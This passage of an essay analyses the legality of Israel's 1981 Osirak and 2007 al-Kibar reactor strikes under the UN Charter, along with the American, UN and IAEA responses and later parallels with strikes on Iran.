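Blum also argued that Israel could not trust the NPT. He said the treaty assumed conditions of peace. Almost half the members of the Arab League were not bound by it, and some that had joined had disclaimed any obligation to Israel under it. He relied too on a memorandum by three French scientists, published in May 1981, which made many of Richter's criticisms of the inspections in Iraq.

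Blum was less careful with the numbers. On 12 June he said that 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium would let Iraq make one bomb. A week later he cited the French scientists' conclusion that Iraq already had enough for two, though it had only about 12 kilograms.

Israel offered a regional treaty as a substitute for the NPT. Since 1974 it had proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone, modelled on the Latin American one, which all the states of the region would negotiate directly with one another. Iraq rejected the idea in 1980, and its delegate questioned Israel's right to sit on the UN committee discussing it. Direct talks would have required Arab governments to deal with a state they did not recognise. Israel could therefore make the offer with little risk of having to open Dimona to inspection, though that does not prove the offer was insincere.

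Governments that supported the NPT objected to the lesson other members might draw from the raid, since a state that expects an attack on its inspected sites has less reason to let inspectors in. Margaret Thatcher told the House of Commons that Iraq had signed the treaty and accepted inspections, but "neither of these facts protected her". Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's director general, told the Council that Israel had in effect attacked the safeguards system as well as the reactor.

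This objection carries less weight in the Syrian case. Syria had hidden al-Kibar from the inspectors, so Israel did not attack a safeguarded site, although it was still enforcing a treaty it had refused to join. A deeper objection applies to both raids. Tom Ruys (2018), in *Israel's Airstrike Against Iraq's Osiraq Nuclear Reactor*, argues that a right of preventive self-defence would let powerful states choose who may have nuclear weapons while improving their own. Distrust of Iraq may have been justified, and Syria was cheating, but Israel judged and punished both states while also benefiting from keeping its presumed nuclear monopoly.

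### When a state may use force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids members to threaten or use force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any State", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The Charter allows force if the Security Council authorises it, and Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The Council authorised neither of Israel's raids, so their legality depends on self-defence.

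Lawyers disagree about what Article 51 permits before an attack. Some take "if an armed attack occurs" literally. Others argue that the word "inherent" preserved an older customary right to strike first when an attack is imminent. They usually take the test for that right from the Caroline incident. In December 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation". He added that the force used must not be excessive.

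A small minority would also allow force against a threat that is not yet imminent. In an article quoted by Middle East Eye, the legal scholar Marko Milanovic writes that most international lawyers consider this position "legally untenable".

| Reading of Article 51 | What must have happened | Osirak and al-Kibar |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | An armed attack has begun | Unlawful |
| Caroline test | An attack is imminent and force is the only way to stop it | Unlawful |
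| Preventive | A hostile state is developing a weapon it might use later | Arguably lawful |

Ruys accepts that even the literal reading allows a state to intercept an attack already in motion before it does any damage, for example by sinking a fleet on its way to bombard that state's coast. But he does not think a general right of anticipatory self-defence survived the Charter. In his view, anyone who claims one must show from state practice since 1945 that governments have come to accept it.

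### Israel's case before the Security Council

Blum told the Council that Israel had acted "well within the meaning of Article 51". On 12 and 19 June he quoted several eminent lawyers, including Humphrey Waldock, then president of the International Court of Justice. Waldock had said in 1952 that it would be a "travesty" of the Charter to make a state wait for "the first and perhaps fatal blow".

Blum argued that nuclear weapons had made the Caroline test obsolete. Because one attack could now destroy a small country, he said, the right of self-defence had to begin earlier. He added, with some sarcasm, that it was apparently lawful for Iraq to build something that could kill several hundred thousand Israelis but unlawful for Israel to stop it.

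The authorities Blum quoted support a narrower claim. Waldock was describing an "assailant" about to strike. Iraq had no weapon to strike with. Blum expected it to acquire a nuclear capability only by the mid-1980s, and Begin also spoke of a delay of up to four years, so both men were predicting a danger that might be several years away.

The imminent event was the reactor's start-up, which Blum said was less than a month away. In effect, Israel based its right to strike on its last chance to prevent an attack safely, rather than on the last moment before an attack. This has some logic, since a threatened state cares about its last chance to act, whenever that comes. But that chance can come long before anyone has decided to attack, and its timing depends partly on the threatened state's own military limits. Under this test, a state with weaker bombers might have to strike earlier and would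 then have the right to do so.

Otunnu objected more simply that Israel had planned and rehearsed the raid for months, which he thought was plainly inconsistent with an emergency that left "no moment for deliberation". Long preparation does not by itself rule out an emergency, because any competent military rehearses for emergencies. But Israel's ministers had approved the raid in principle in October 1980, when no attack on Israel was under way or in prospect.

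Under the Caroline test, force must also be the only option. Blum said years of diplomacy had failed. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, replied that Israel had not exhausted diplomacy, and Japan's ambassador said Israel should have taken its suspicions to the IAEA. Israel could fairly answer that France had refused to change the contract and that the IAEA had no power to cancel it. But Israel had never asked the Council to deal with Osirak, and by its own estimate it still had several years.

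Israel did best on the requirement of restraint. Its aircraft attacked a single site for less than two minutes, on a day when Israel expected few people to be there. Neil Kaplan, one of the few scholars who accepted the claim of self-defence, stressed this restraint in 1982. He conceded that no nuclear attack was imminent but thought the threat grave enough to justify a response limited to the reactor. However, a limited attack can still be illegal if the state had no right to attack.

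### The argument from a state of war

On 11 June the Israel Foreign Ministry (1981) pointed out that Iraq had declared itself at war with Israel since 1948 and had refused to sign an armistice. Blum repeated this in the Council. If the war had never ended, Osirak was a target in it, and Israel did not need to show that a new attack was imminent.

*A legal defense of the Israeli raid*, published in The Christian Science Monitor that June, took the argument furthest. It argued that Israel did not have to prove that Iraq was making bombs, because a country at war may bomb a reactor just as it may bomb an ordinary power station that helps the enemy's war effort. The Israeli jurist Yoram Dinstein became the most prominent scholar to defend the raid in this way.

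The British government rejected the argument that a state of war between Israel and Iraq justified the strike. Douglas Hurd, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that Iraq had not fought Israel since 1973 and that a merely formal state of war could not justify "an unprovoked attack of this kind" (Hansard, 1981). Ruys adds that the UN Charter does not recognise a "state of war" as an exception to Article 2(4)'s ban on the use of force. Israel did not claim that the ban no longer applied between the two countries, and no other government treated the state of war as a valid justification.

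Blum had accused Iraq of demanding the benefits of international law without accepting its duties. Otunnu quoted this back at him as the wise words of "Professor Yehuda Blum". The argument that Israel and Iraq were still at war avoids the problem of imminence, but it would also have given Iraq the same rights as Israel and made Dimona at least as legitimate a target as Osirak. Israel would then have lost its special claim to be the defender.

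### Anthony D'Amato and the other scholars

The American lawyer Anthony D'Amato defended the raid but rejected both of Israel's main arguments. He wrote that scholars were "nearly unanimous" in thinking the raid illegal, but he argued that Article 2(4) did not forbid it. Israel had taken no Iraqi territory and had not tried to change Iraq's government, so in his view Iraq's territorial integrity and political independence were intact.

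Under this reading, any state could bomb another as long as it withdrew afterwards, and Iraq could have used the same argument to justify a raid on Dimona. Ruys objects that the Charter's drafting history shows the ban on force was meant to cover all force between states. He also cites the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice rejected Britain's defence of a limited naval operation in Albanian waters.

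D'Amato also argues more broadly, in the abstract of *Israel's Air Strike upon the Iraqi Nuclear Reactor* (D'Amato 2010, first published in 1983), that nuclear weapons are destructive enough to call into question any inherited rule on the use of force across borders. This is a serious argument for changing the law, but it does not show that governments had changed it by 1981. In his later retrospective, *Israel's Air Strike Against the Osiraq Reactor* (D'Amato 2010), he dismisses the state-of-war defence, writing that the world would treat each new outbreak of fighting as a separate breach of the peace, whatever Israel and Iraq called their relationship.

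The critics disagreed about the facts. Mallison and Mallison, in *The Israeli Aerial Attack of June 7, 1981*, framed the issue as a choice between aggression and self-defence, and according to Ruys they concluded that Israel had relied on unverified assumptions and misleading statements. Matt Nydell, by contrast, accepted that Israel had good reason to think Iraq wanted a bomb and little hope of stopping it peacefully. He still found the raid unlawful because its purpose was to keep Iraq from gaining power in the future, not to stop an attack.

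### Osirak and al-Kibar as precedents

Customary international law develops from what states do and what they accept as lawful, so a new claim needs support from other governments. Ruys finds that none supported the Osirak raid. Sweden warned that Israel's version of self-defence could expand almost without limit, to cover any future danger a state chose to imagine. Ruys concludes that states firmly rejected preventive self-defence in 1981 but left open whether a state might strike first against an imminent attack. Britain and Sierra Leone used the language of the Caroline test, while China and Mexico insisted on an actual armed attack.

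Al-Kibar is an even less useful precedent for Israel. In 2007 Israel did not report the raid to the Security Council or offer any legal justification, so other governments had no claim of self-defence to accept. Syria's breach of its safeguards agreement would have given Israel a stronger political case than it had in 1981, but neither the Charter nor the NPT allows one state to bomb another as punishment for such a breach.

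In strategic terms, Berenji describes Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 as a third application of the Begin Doctrine, after Osirak and al-Kibar. The attack revived the legal dispute, largely over the same questions as in 1981: whether Article 51 allows a state to use force before it is attacked, and how imminent that attack must be. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) finds no Security Council authorisation and no valid claim of self-defence. The Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) reaches the same conclusion on self-defence, but also considers whether the aim of stopping proliferation might excuse the attack or reduce Israel's responsibility.

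Israel was more guarded in 2025 than under Begin. In its letter to the Security Council of 17 June, it cited an "existential and imminent threat" but did not expressly invoke self-defence or Article 51, according to Just Security, an American legal website. The word "imminent" brought the claim closer to the Caroline test than Blum's argument had been.

A version of the state-of-war argument also returned. Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie argue that Israel and Iran were already in an armed conflict when Israel attacked, a case the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law discusses in a reply. Their position is stronger than Israel's was in 1981, because Israel and Iran had exchanged direct fire in 2024, whereas Iraq had last fought Israel in 1973. Corn and Kittrie would still have to show that the earlier fighting had not ended, and that it justified a much larger campaign.

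Governments have been less critical of the attacks on Iran than they were of the Osirak strike in 1981. In 2025 the United States, France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself, according to Just Security. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen described a "momentous gap" between lawyers, most of whom considered the attack illegal, and the many governments that reacted mildly or supported it. Their Just Security article, *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran*, treats the gap as a possible sign of a deeper crisis in international law. *Aggression, Plain and Simple*, also in Just Security, replies that the attack was a war of aggression and a clear violation of the Charter.

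Mild reactions to the strikes on Iran could eventually help change the law, but only if governments meant them as acceptance of a legal claim. Alliances and dislike of Iran's government could explain the reactions equally well. On 11 March 2026 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2817, which demanded that Iran stop attacking its neighbours and did not mention the American and Israeli strikes. Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026) attributes that omission to the veto, not to a finding that the strikes were lawful. The United States could also have vetoed Resolution 487 in 1981, but it voted for the resolution, which called the Osirak raid a clear violation of the Charter.

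## Condemnation and light punishment in 1981

The United States was willing to condemn the Osirak raid but not to let the Security Council punish Israel for it. Three days after the attack, Secretary of State Alexander Haig told Israel's ambassador in Washington, Ephraim Evron, that the United States would veto any sanctions but would support a resolution worded like its own condemnation of the raid. Evron reported the conversation in the Israeli Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Telegram from Washington embassy to Foreign Office* (1981). Kirkpatrick then negotiated the text with Iraq's foreign minister, Saadoon Hammadi, and all 15 members of the Council voted for it on 19 June.

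### What the Council demanded

In Resolution 487, the UN Security Council "strongly" condemned the raid, told Israel not to repeat it or threaten to, and called it a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. It also affirmed Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme. The Council called on Israel "urgently to place its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards" and considered Iraq "entitled to appropriate redress" for the destruction. These last two provisions would have required concessions from Israel, which did not comply with them.

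The Security Council gave itself no means of enforcing either demand. Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Council impose binding sanctions once it finds a threat to the peace or an act of aggression. Resolution 487 does not invoke Chapter VII or use the word "aggression". Uganda's delegate said he would have wanted both, according to the Council's record of the meeting. Hammadi blamed the American veto for the lack of sanctions and said it would encourage Israel to attack again.

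After the vote, Kirkpatrick narrowed what the United States had agreed to. She said her government considered the raid a violation of the Charter solely because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means, which left open whether a raid would have been lawful after diplomacy had failed. She added that redress had to be understood in "the full legal context of the relationships that exist in the region". Israel could therefore argue that it owed nothing to a country that claimed to be at war with it.

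Israel rejected the whole resolution. Blum asked what reward a country deserved for planning the nuclear obliteration of another, and said Israel would treat the text "with the respect it deserves". There is no record of Israel paying Iraq for the reactor.

Dimona is still outside safeguards. Blum pointed out that some permanent members of the Council had not met its demand for safeguards themselves because they did not belong to the NPT. France and China did not join until 1992. The IAEA's members recalled the Council's demand in a 1987 resolution on Israel's nuclear capabilities, adopted by 48 votes to 29 with 12 abstentions (Jewish Virtual Library, *IAEA General Conference Resolution on Israel's Nuclear Capability*, 1987).

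### The warnings that Reagan's team missed

Begin telephoned the American ambassador, Samuel Lewis, at 7.40 on the evening of the raid to say that Israel had destroyed the reactor. The news surprised Washington. President Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary, "I swear I believe Armageddon is near," according to the Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak*.

His government should have been less surprised. Two days later, in the secret cable *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility*, Lewis (1981) suggested to Haig that the change of administration had left "a gap in our institutional memory", and listed what he had reported to President Jimmy Carter's administration in 1980.

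On 17 July 1980 Begin had asked Lewis to send Carter an emotional appeal to stop further uranium shipments to Iraq. Lewis forwarded it with a warning that Israel might act alone within six months, possibly by bombing. American officials took five weeks to produce a reply meant to reassure Begin, but he told Lewis that "Israel does not intend to rely on promises."

On 29 September the embassy reported signs that Israel was tempted to attack under cover of the Iran–Iraq War. Iran bombed the site the next day, and Lewis came to believe, though he was guessing, that Israel had called off a raid of its own. Begin's cabinet did not approve an attack in principle until October, so any plan in September must have been at an earlier stage than Lewis assumed.

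Lewis last discussed the subject with Begin on 17 December, six weeks after Reagan won the election. He told Begin that American and Israeli experts broadly agreed about Iraq's programme, and that hasty action would be a severe setback for peace in the region. By then the White House had grown reluctant to keep Begin informed, for reasons Lewis "could not divine". He had instructions to report the meeting only by letter to an assistant secretary of state, outside the normal cable traffic. In that letter, one of his clearest warnings, he wrote that the new administration, due to take office a month later, should be carefully briefed on the danger of an Israeli strike. The Wilson Center adds that Lewis also contacted Reagan's transition team himself, and that the new administration either lost his reports or dismissed them.

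Lewis thought the end of these talks might have contributed to Israel's decision. The Wilson Center goes further and suggests that Begin took Washington's silence as consent, though it concedes that a better-informed administration might still have failed to stop him. That concession seems right. Begin had told Lewis in December that diplomacy was not working, and his ministers had already approved the raid, though more talks might have changed its date.

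The gap in knowledge mainly concerned Israel's plans, because Haig knew about the reactor and the failed American lobbying of France and Italy. Reagan seems not to have known even about the lobbying. *Telegram from Washington Embassy to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (Ben-Zur, 1981) describes his meeting with Evron on 11 June. Evron told him that the United States had asked France and Italy not to supply Iraq with nuclear fuel. Reagan replied that if the United States had known of the danger, it would have asked France not to supply it.

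In a memo dated 15 June, national security adviser Richard Allen and Douglas Feith, a member of Allen's staff, warned Reagan that careless public statements might provoke Israel to issue "accurate contradictions" (Feith and Allen, 1981, *Diplomatic Background to Israeli Raid on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor*). The next day Reagan told reporters that he would have welcomed a chance to intervene with the French (Jewish Virtual Library, 1981, *Ronald Reagan Administration*).

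### Weinberger, Haig and the F-16s

Israel had bombed Osirak with American aircraft, which it had agreed to use only for defence. If the president or Congress had formally found a substantial violation of that agreement, American law could have ended arms sales to Israel.

According to Evron's telegram, Haig said that at a National Security Council meeting on 10 June, Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defence, had demanded an end to all military aid to Israel. Haig and Allen opposed him, and the council decided to hold back four F-16s due to leave for Israel that week. Haig had promised Evron the day before that there would be no punishment. He blamed the Pentagon for announcing that it was considering a freeze, which he called an outrage.

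Pentagon officials had prepared a paper for Weinberger before the meeting, and an Israeli diplomat passed on its contents at second hand (Ben-Zur (1981), in *Telegram from Washington Embassy to Foreign Office*). The officials argued that if the United States was going to fight with Israel, the first year of a presidency was the best time, and they listed six possible responses. The Reagan administration took up most of them in some form, but only one did Israel any harm.

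| Pentagon option | What the administration did |
|---|---|
| Cut economic aid | Made no cut |
| Halt or suspend arms sales | Delayed some aircraft until August |
| Demand international oversight of Dimona | Voted for Resolution 487, which called for safeguards |
| Demand that Israel sign the NPT | Told the Council that all nations should join |
| Condemn Israel at the UN | Voted for Resolution 487 |
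| Compensate Iraq | Voted for the paragraph on redress, with a reservation |

Most of the evidence about Weinberger comes from Israeli diplomats who had talked to Haig, and Haig had an interest in blaming a rival. JTA's *White House Denies Security Advisors Differed over Penalty for Israel* reports that when Begin made the same accusation in public, the State Department replied that the president's advisers had made a unified recommendation, and Weinberger denied having asked for harsher penalties. The advisers could still have argued before agreeing on a recommendation. British files also suggest that Weinberger was angry. The Jewish Chronicle's *Israel's raid on Osirak* reports that a British embassy official overheard him say that Begin "must have lost control of his senses".

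Haig's side prevailed. On 12 June Reagan approved Haig's proposal to condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment", according to the archive's summary of *U.S. Strategy for UN Security Council Meeting on the Israeli Raid*, a memo in which Walter Stoessel (1981), a senior State Department official, passed on the proposal. Three days later Allen advised Reagan that he was "not required to make a legal determination" on whether Israel had broken American law. Allen (1981) wrote in *Political Strategy for Responding to Israeli Attack* that the raid was "to be treated as a political rather than a legal question". This advice let the administration withhold the aircraft as a gesture without making a finding that might force it to do more.

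In the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*, the historians Giordana Pulcini and Or Rabinowitz, who collected many of these documents, connect the milder line with Lewis's cable. They write that American policy softened about a week after the raid, as officials realised that they should have expected the attack. The cable probably did make officials more cautious in public, but the administration had decided against serious punishment within four days of the raid. Haig had ruled out sanctions by 10 June, and on 11 June Reagan told Evron that he was not reconsidering relations with Israel and had done only the minimum that the law required.

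The administration told Congress that a "substantial violation" might have occurred, and many members felt it had "passed the buck" to them, according to JTA's *Focus on Issues*. Nobody ever ruled on whether there had been a violation. In July Israel bombed Palestinian positions in Beirut, killing 300 civilians by the Lebanese count, and by August the administration was holding back 14 F-16s and two F-15s. It released all 16 in mid-August, about ten weeks after the first suspension. "It wasn't necessary to make a legal judgment," Haig said in NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan allows delivery of fighters to Israel*, adding that the delay had served to express American discomfort. A spokesman for the Palestine Liberation Organisation said that nobody had taken the embargo seriously.

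### The dispute at the IAEA

The IAEA's Board of Governors reacted faster than the Security Council and went further. On 12 June 1981 it condemned the raid and recommended that the IAEA stop giving Israel technical assistance. It also asked the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all members, to consider suspending Israel's membership rights. The United States voted against the Board's resolution.

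At the General Conference that September, Iraq led an attempt to suspend Israel. American and other Western diplomats prevented the suspension after weeks of lobbying, according to *Israel Escapes IAEA Suspension This Year* (1981), a report by the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research. The conference did end technical assistance to Israel, a mild penalty for a country with its own reactor and nuclear scientists. Delegates also agreed to consider suspension again in 1982 if Israel had not complied with Resolution 487.

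By then Israel had annexed the Golan Heights, which it had captured from Syria in 1967, and invaded Lebanon. Delegates debated suspending Israel on 24 September 1982, shortly after massacres in Beirut, which Israeli forces controlled at the time. The IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1983) shows that 43 countries voted for suspension, 27 voted against and 16 abstained. The motion failed because it needed a two-thirds majority, or 47 votes.

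The American delegate, Davis, argued that the IAEA's statute allowed the agency to suspend a member only for "persistent" violations of the statute itself, and only on the Board's recommendation. One raid was not persistent, he said, and the Board had made no such recommendation. Iraq's delegate, Al-Zahawi, answered that the statute required the agency to act in accordance with the UN's principles, and that the United States was threatening to wreck the agency to protect a member that had attacked it. Davis's reading of the statute was the stronger one. Several European governments thought that Israel deserved condemnation but that UN bodies should not expel members. Belgium, for example, called the raid "international piracy" but voted against suspension.

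That afternoon Iraq instead proposed rejecting the credentials of Israel's delegates, on the grounds that Israel was claiming to represent people whose land it had annexed or occupied. The conference approves delegates' credentials each year, usually as a formality, and rejecting them takes only a simple majority. The vote was 40 to 40, and the president, Siazon of the Philippines, announced that the proposal had failed.

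The delegate from Madagascar then said he had been in the room and wanted his vote counted in favour. The agency's legal director advised that a late vote was valid, and Siazon accepted it. Davis objected that the result had already been announced, but lost an appeal by 37 votes to 40. The proposal therefore passed by 41 votes to 40, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1983).

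The British, American and Italian delegations walked out. France stayed but called the late vote unprecedented. Israel lost little immediately, because the vote came on the last afternoon of the conference. The consequences for the IAEA were worse. Its director general told the UN General Assembly later that year that the United States had reduced its participation and suspended its contributions.

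Reagan lifted the boycott in February 1983. Pulcini and Rabinowitz write that the United States returned once the agency had clarified Israel's status, and that the administration acknowledged there was no substitute for IAEA safeguards. When Israel's opponents challenged its credentials again that autumn, the IAEA record includes a warning that the United States would withdraw once more if they succeeded. By then Osirak was only part of the dispute, and Iraq based its case against Israel's credentials mainly on the occupied territories.

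### France, Britain, Egypt and the Arab states

France had lost a citizen and an expensive export. Its ambassador told the Security Council that force would not make Israel safer and that French nuclear exports met every international requirement. He added that France was committed to Israel's existence and security. Britain also condemned the raid, and its diplomats privately viewed Begin much as Weinberger did. At the IAEA in September 1981, France and Britain joined eight other European governments in sponsoring a separate draft resolution, and in 1982 both voted against suspending Israel.

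Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, was in the most awkward position. He had made peace with Israel in 1979 and had met Begin three days before the raid, so other Arabs accused him of knowing about it in advance. He sent Reagan a personal message, which Haig said had strongly influenced the decision to withhold the F-16s. But Egypt kept its peace treaty and abstained in the IAEA votes on Israel's suspension and credentials.

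Time reported that the other Arab governments briefly put aside their quarrels and asked the UN for "binding sanctions". Evron assured Reagan that many of them had not "shed a tear" over Iraq's loss. It was in his interest to say this, but it is plausible at least for Syria, which was on bad terms with Iraq and supported Iran in the war.

### Why the penalties stayed small

The American alliance with Israel is enough to explain the lack of sanctions. Sanctions required a Security Council resolution, which the United States was ready to veto. The United States was also Israel's largest arms supplier, so only it could have applied serious pressure outside the UN. Reagan also sympathised with Israel's reasons. At his press conference on 16 June he said that Israel "might have sincerely believed it was a defensive move". Asked about Israel's refusal to sign the NPT, he said he had not given it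 much thought.

Relations with Arab governments explain more than the alliance does about why the United States imposed a penalty at all and voted for such a strong condemnation. Reagan told Evron that he needed Arab trust for the mission of Philip Habib, an American envoy who was trying to prevent a war between Israel and Syria in Lebanon. Saudi Arabia was helping Habib, and Israel's aircraft had just crossed Saudi territory without permission.

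Rivalry with Moscow does little to explain why the penalties were light, because both sides in Washington could appeal to it. Pentagon officials thought that the raid had helped the Soviet Union by damaging America's standing with Arabs, which was a reason to be tough on Israel. CIA analysts supported this concern in July, writing that if the United States did not restrain Israel, Arab leaders would look elsewhere for security, which would give the Soviet Union an opening (Jewish Virtual Library's *CIA Analysis of Israeli Destruction of Iraqi Nuclear Reactor* (1981)). Evron, however, told Haig that punishing Israel would encourage Moscow and make Syria more stubborn.

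Sadat's embarrassment was a reason to punish Israel, but Israel had not yet finished withdrawing from Sinai, which its peace treaty with Egypt required by April 1982. Evron told Haig that by breaking an agreement to deliver aircraft, the United States would set "a dangerous precedent, also with regard to the implementation of the peace treaty". This could be read as a hint that Israel might reconsider its own obligations. None of the American documents shows that his remark changed anyone's mind, but a long embargo would have made the withdrawal harder for Begin to defend at home.

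Iraq's war with Iran mattered mainly because it tied down Iraq's army, so Iraq could not risk a second war. Iraq had also started the war by invading Iran, which made it a less sympathetic victim of aggression. Hammadi accepted a resolution without sanctions, and Kirkpatrick praised his restraint. Saddam and other senior officials even thought the raid had helped them by winning Iraq sympathy, according to Shafaq News (2021), which republished an essay by the National Security Archive, an American research group.

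Leniency may have hurt American interests. The Wilson Center argues that the quarrels of 1981, including one over American arms for Saudi Arabia, weakened Reagan's influence just as Begin bombed Beirut, annexed the Golan Heights and invaded Lebanon. Each of those decisions had its own causes, so it is hard to say whether a longer embargo would have prevented any of them. But Begin learned in 1981 that the penalty for an unannounced attack with American aircraft would be a delay of about ten weeks in deliveries.

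### Later American praise

American opinion of the raid changed after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and an American-led coalition drove it out the following year. In 1991 Dick Cheney, then secretary of defence, called the Israeli operation "outstanding" and said it had made the American task in that war much easier. Bill Clinton said in 2005 that, in retrospect, the raid had been a good thing because it had kept Saddam from developing nuclear power. Both men were judging the raid's result, not Israel's right to attack.

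According to the Arms Control Association, governments and experts who had condemned the Osirak raid came to see it as proof that force could stop a weapons programme without serious repercussions for the attacker. Supporters of preventive strikes relied heavily on this example after 2002, when George W. Bush's administration made such attacks part of its security strategy.

The light penalties of 1981 are good evidence for the claim about repercussions. It is much more doubtful that the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. In 1991, when Cheney was US defence secretary, American forces had to bomb the same nuclear centre, and by then Iraq's weapons programme was far larger than the one Israel had attacked.

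## American acquiescence and international silence in 2007

Begin told the Americans about the 1981 Osirak raid after it happened, but Olmert told them about the al-Kibar reactor more than four months before he attacked it, and asked the United States to destroy it. President George W. Bush refused, but he neither stopped Israel nor punished it. The UN Security Council, which had condemned the Osirak raid within 12 days, never met to discuss the attack on al-Kibar.

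### The debate in Washington

On 18 April 2007 Israel's defence minister, Amir Peretz, told his American counterpart, Robert Gates, about the reactor. Olmert also sent Dagan, the head of Mossad, to Washington with the photographs. Elliott Abrams, then a deputy national security adviser, took notes at the main White House meetings. In *Bombing the Syrian Nuclear Reactor*, Abrams (2013) recalls Dagan saying that every Israeli policymaker who had seen the evidence agreed the reactor had to go.

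Bush told his intelligence chiefs to be certain and to let nothing leak. These orders conflicted, because checking the evidence meant showing it to more people. According to Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence*, officials gave the evidence to two small groups with opposite instructions. An outside analyst had to show that the building at al-Kibar was a reactor, and a team of CIA analysts had to show that it was something else. The best alternative explanation the CIA team could find was that the building was a fake reactor.

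Bush's advisers then considered how to get rid of the reactor. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Peter Pace, assured Bush that bombing the site would not be difficult. The advisers also considered a commando raid, but the commandos might not have been able to carry enough explosives, and Syria might have captured them. The CIA studied sabotage, but its deputy director thought it was unlikely to succeed.

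The diplomatic plan was to reveal the reactor at a session of the IAEA's board, demand inspections and a halt to construction, and go to the Security Council if Syria refused. In Ynetnews' *Ex-CIA director*, Michael Hayden, then the CIA's director, describes a tougher version in which the United States would have given Syria a few days or weeks to dismantle the building before bombing it.

Both versions depended on a threat that would have weakened once the Americans made it public. Abrams thought Assad would put a kindergarten next to the reactor. Hayden worried that Assad would take some of the 7,000 American citizens in Syria hostage. Assad could also have stalled until the reactor was running.

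Vice-President Dick Cheney wanted an American strike, which he thought would also deter Iran and North Korea. At a meeting on 17 June, he was the only one to argue for it. Cheney wrote in a memoir quoted by CBS News that when Bush asked who agreed, "not a single hand went up". Abrams kept his hand down because he wanted Israel to do the bombing and recover the reputation it had lost in Lebanon the year before.

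Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, favoured diplomacy. Makovsky reports that the Lebanon war had shaken her faith in Israel's military judgment and that she feared a new war with Syria and Hezbollah. She was also pursuing nuclear talks with North Korea and planning a Middle East peace conference at Annapolis. Abrams suspected her of wanting to keep Israel dependent on Washington so that it would make concessions to the Palestinians. His only evidence was her opposition to an increase in military aid, and the reasons Makovsky gives are enough to explain her position.

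Gates opposed an Israeli strike almost as strongly as an American one. In passages of his memoir quoted in *Robert Gates on How Israel & Saudi Arabia Pressure US into Wars*, he predicted that an American attack would cause a "firestorm" in the Middle East, Europe and the United States, and complained that Israel was holding American policy hostage. He wanted Bush to tell Olmert that American political support and military aid were at stake. According to Abrams's 2012 Washington Examiner column *Bob Gates and Israel*, Gates also dismissed Israel's prediction that Assad would stay quiet as an attempt to manipulate the United States.

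Gaps in the intelligence helped persuade Bush not to bomb the reactor. Hayden was sure about the reactor but could not find the rest of a weapons programme. He recalls Bush concluding that this was "not imminent danger, and therefore, we will not do this". Bush came close to applying the traditional test of imminence, although he had led the United States into Iraq on a much looser standard. In his memoir he also warned of "severe blowback" from bombing a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Waterboarding and other 'Decision Points' in Bush's war on terror*.

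The Brookings Institution's *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) argues that the false reports about Iraq's weapons had left the intelligence agencies unwilling to support another large operation based mainly on their own findings. Hayden more or less agreed, saying that the United States had "used up all of our preemptive attack chips". When the journalist Bob Woodward later suggested that Cheney had failed to learn from such intelligence failures, three officials who had taken part in the debate called his account misleading (Abrams, Cohen and Edelman, *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat*, 2011).

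### What Olmert and Bush told each other

Olmert made his case to Bush in person on 19 June. According to Katz, in *Book excerpt*, they spoke partly in the president's private residence, where nobody recorded conversations. Bush said the CIA could not find a team working on a warhead. Olmert replied that Syria would not need a missile, since the United States had dropped its own atomic bombs from aircraft, and Syrian planes could be over Israel within a minute of take-off. His reply did not address the reprocessing plant, which was also missing.

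Olmert also argued that an American strike would frighten Iran. In *Here's the inside story*, an interview All Israel News published years later, he says he wanted the United States to announce its strike publicly. If Israel attacked, however, he wanted everyone to keep quiet, and he told Cheney so at dinner that evening. Cheney disagreed because he thought Iran would learn nothing from a secret raid. Publicity would have strengthened the warning to Iran, but it would also have put more pressure on Assad to retaliate.

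On 12 July Bush told his advisers that he would send Assad an ultimatum to dismantle the reactor under the supervision of the five permanent members of the Security Council. Bush telephoned Olmert the next morning.

Bush, Olmert and Abrams, who was listening in the Oval Office, agree on the substance of that call. Bush said he could not justify an attack unless his intelligence agencies told him that Syria had a weapons programme, and that he had chosen diplomacy backed by the threat of force. Abrams had expected Olmert to ask for a day to think, but Olmert answered at once that he was surprised and disappointed, that Israel could not live with the reactor, and that Israel would act if the United States did not. Olmert remembers telling Bush, more politely, that he respected the decision but that responsibility for Israel's existence "lies on my shoulders, not yours".

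Bush quotes Olmert as saying, "George, I'm asking you to bomb the compound," but Abrams objects that this does not match his memory of the July call. Zenko places the remark in the spring, soon after Israel first shared the photographs. If Zenko is right, Bush and Abrams could both be remembering correctly.

#### Whether Bush gave a green light

Bush denied approving the raid. Ynetnews' *Bush book sheds light on Israeli strike in Syria* quotes him as writing that Olmert "hadn't asked for a green light, and I hadn't given one". An Israeli general told Makovsky that Bush had not given a red light either, and that Olmert took this as permission. Lobe's *Gates on the Israeli Tail's Attempt to Wag the Dog in 2007* (2014) quotes a passage in which Gates refers to Bush's "green light" but then complains that Israel attacked after the United States had asked it not to.

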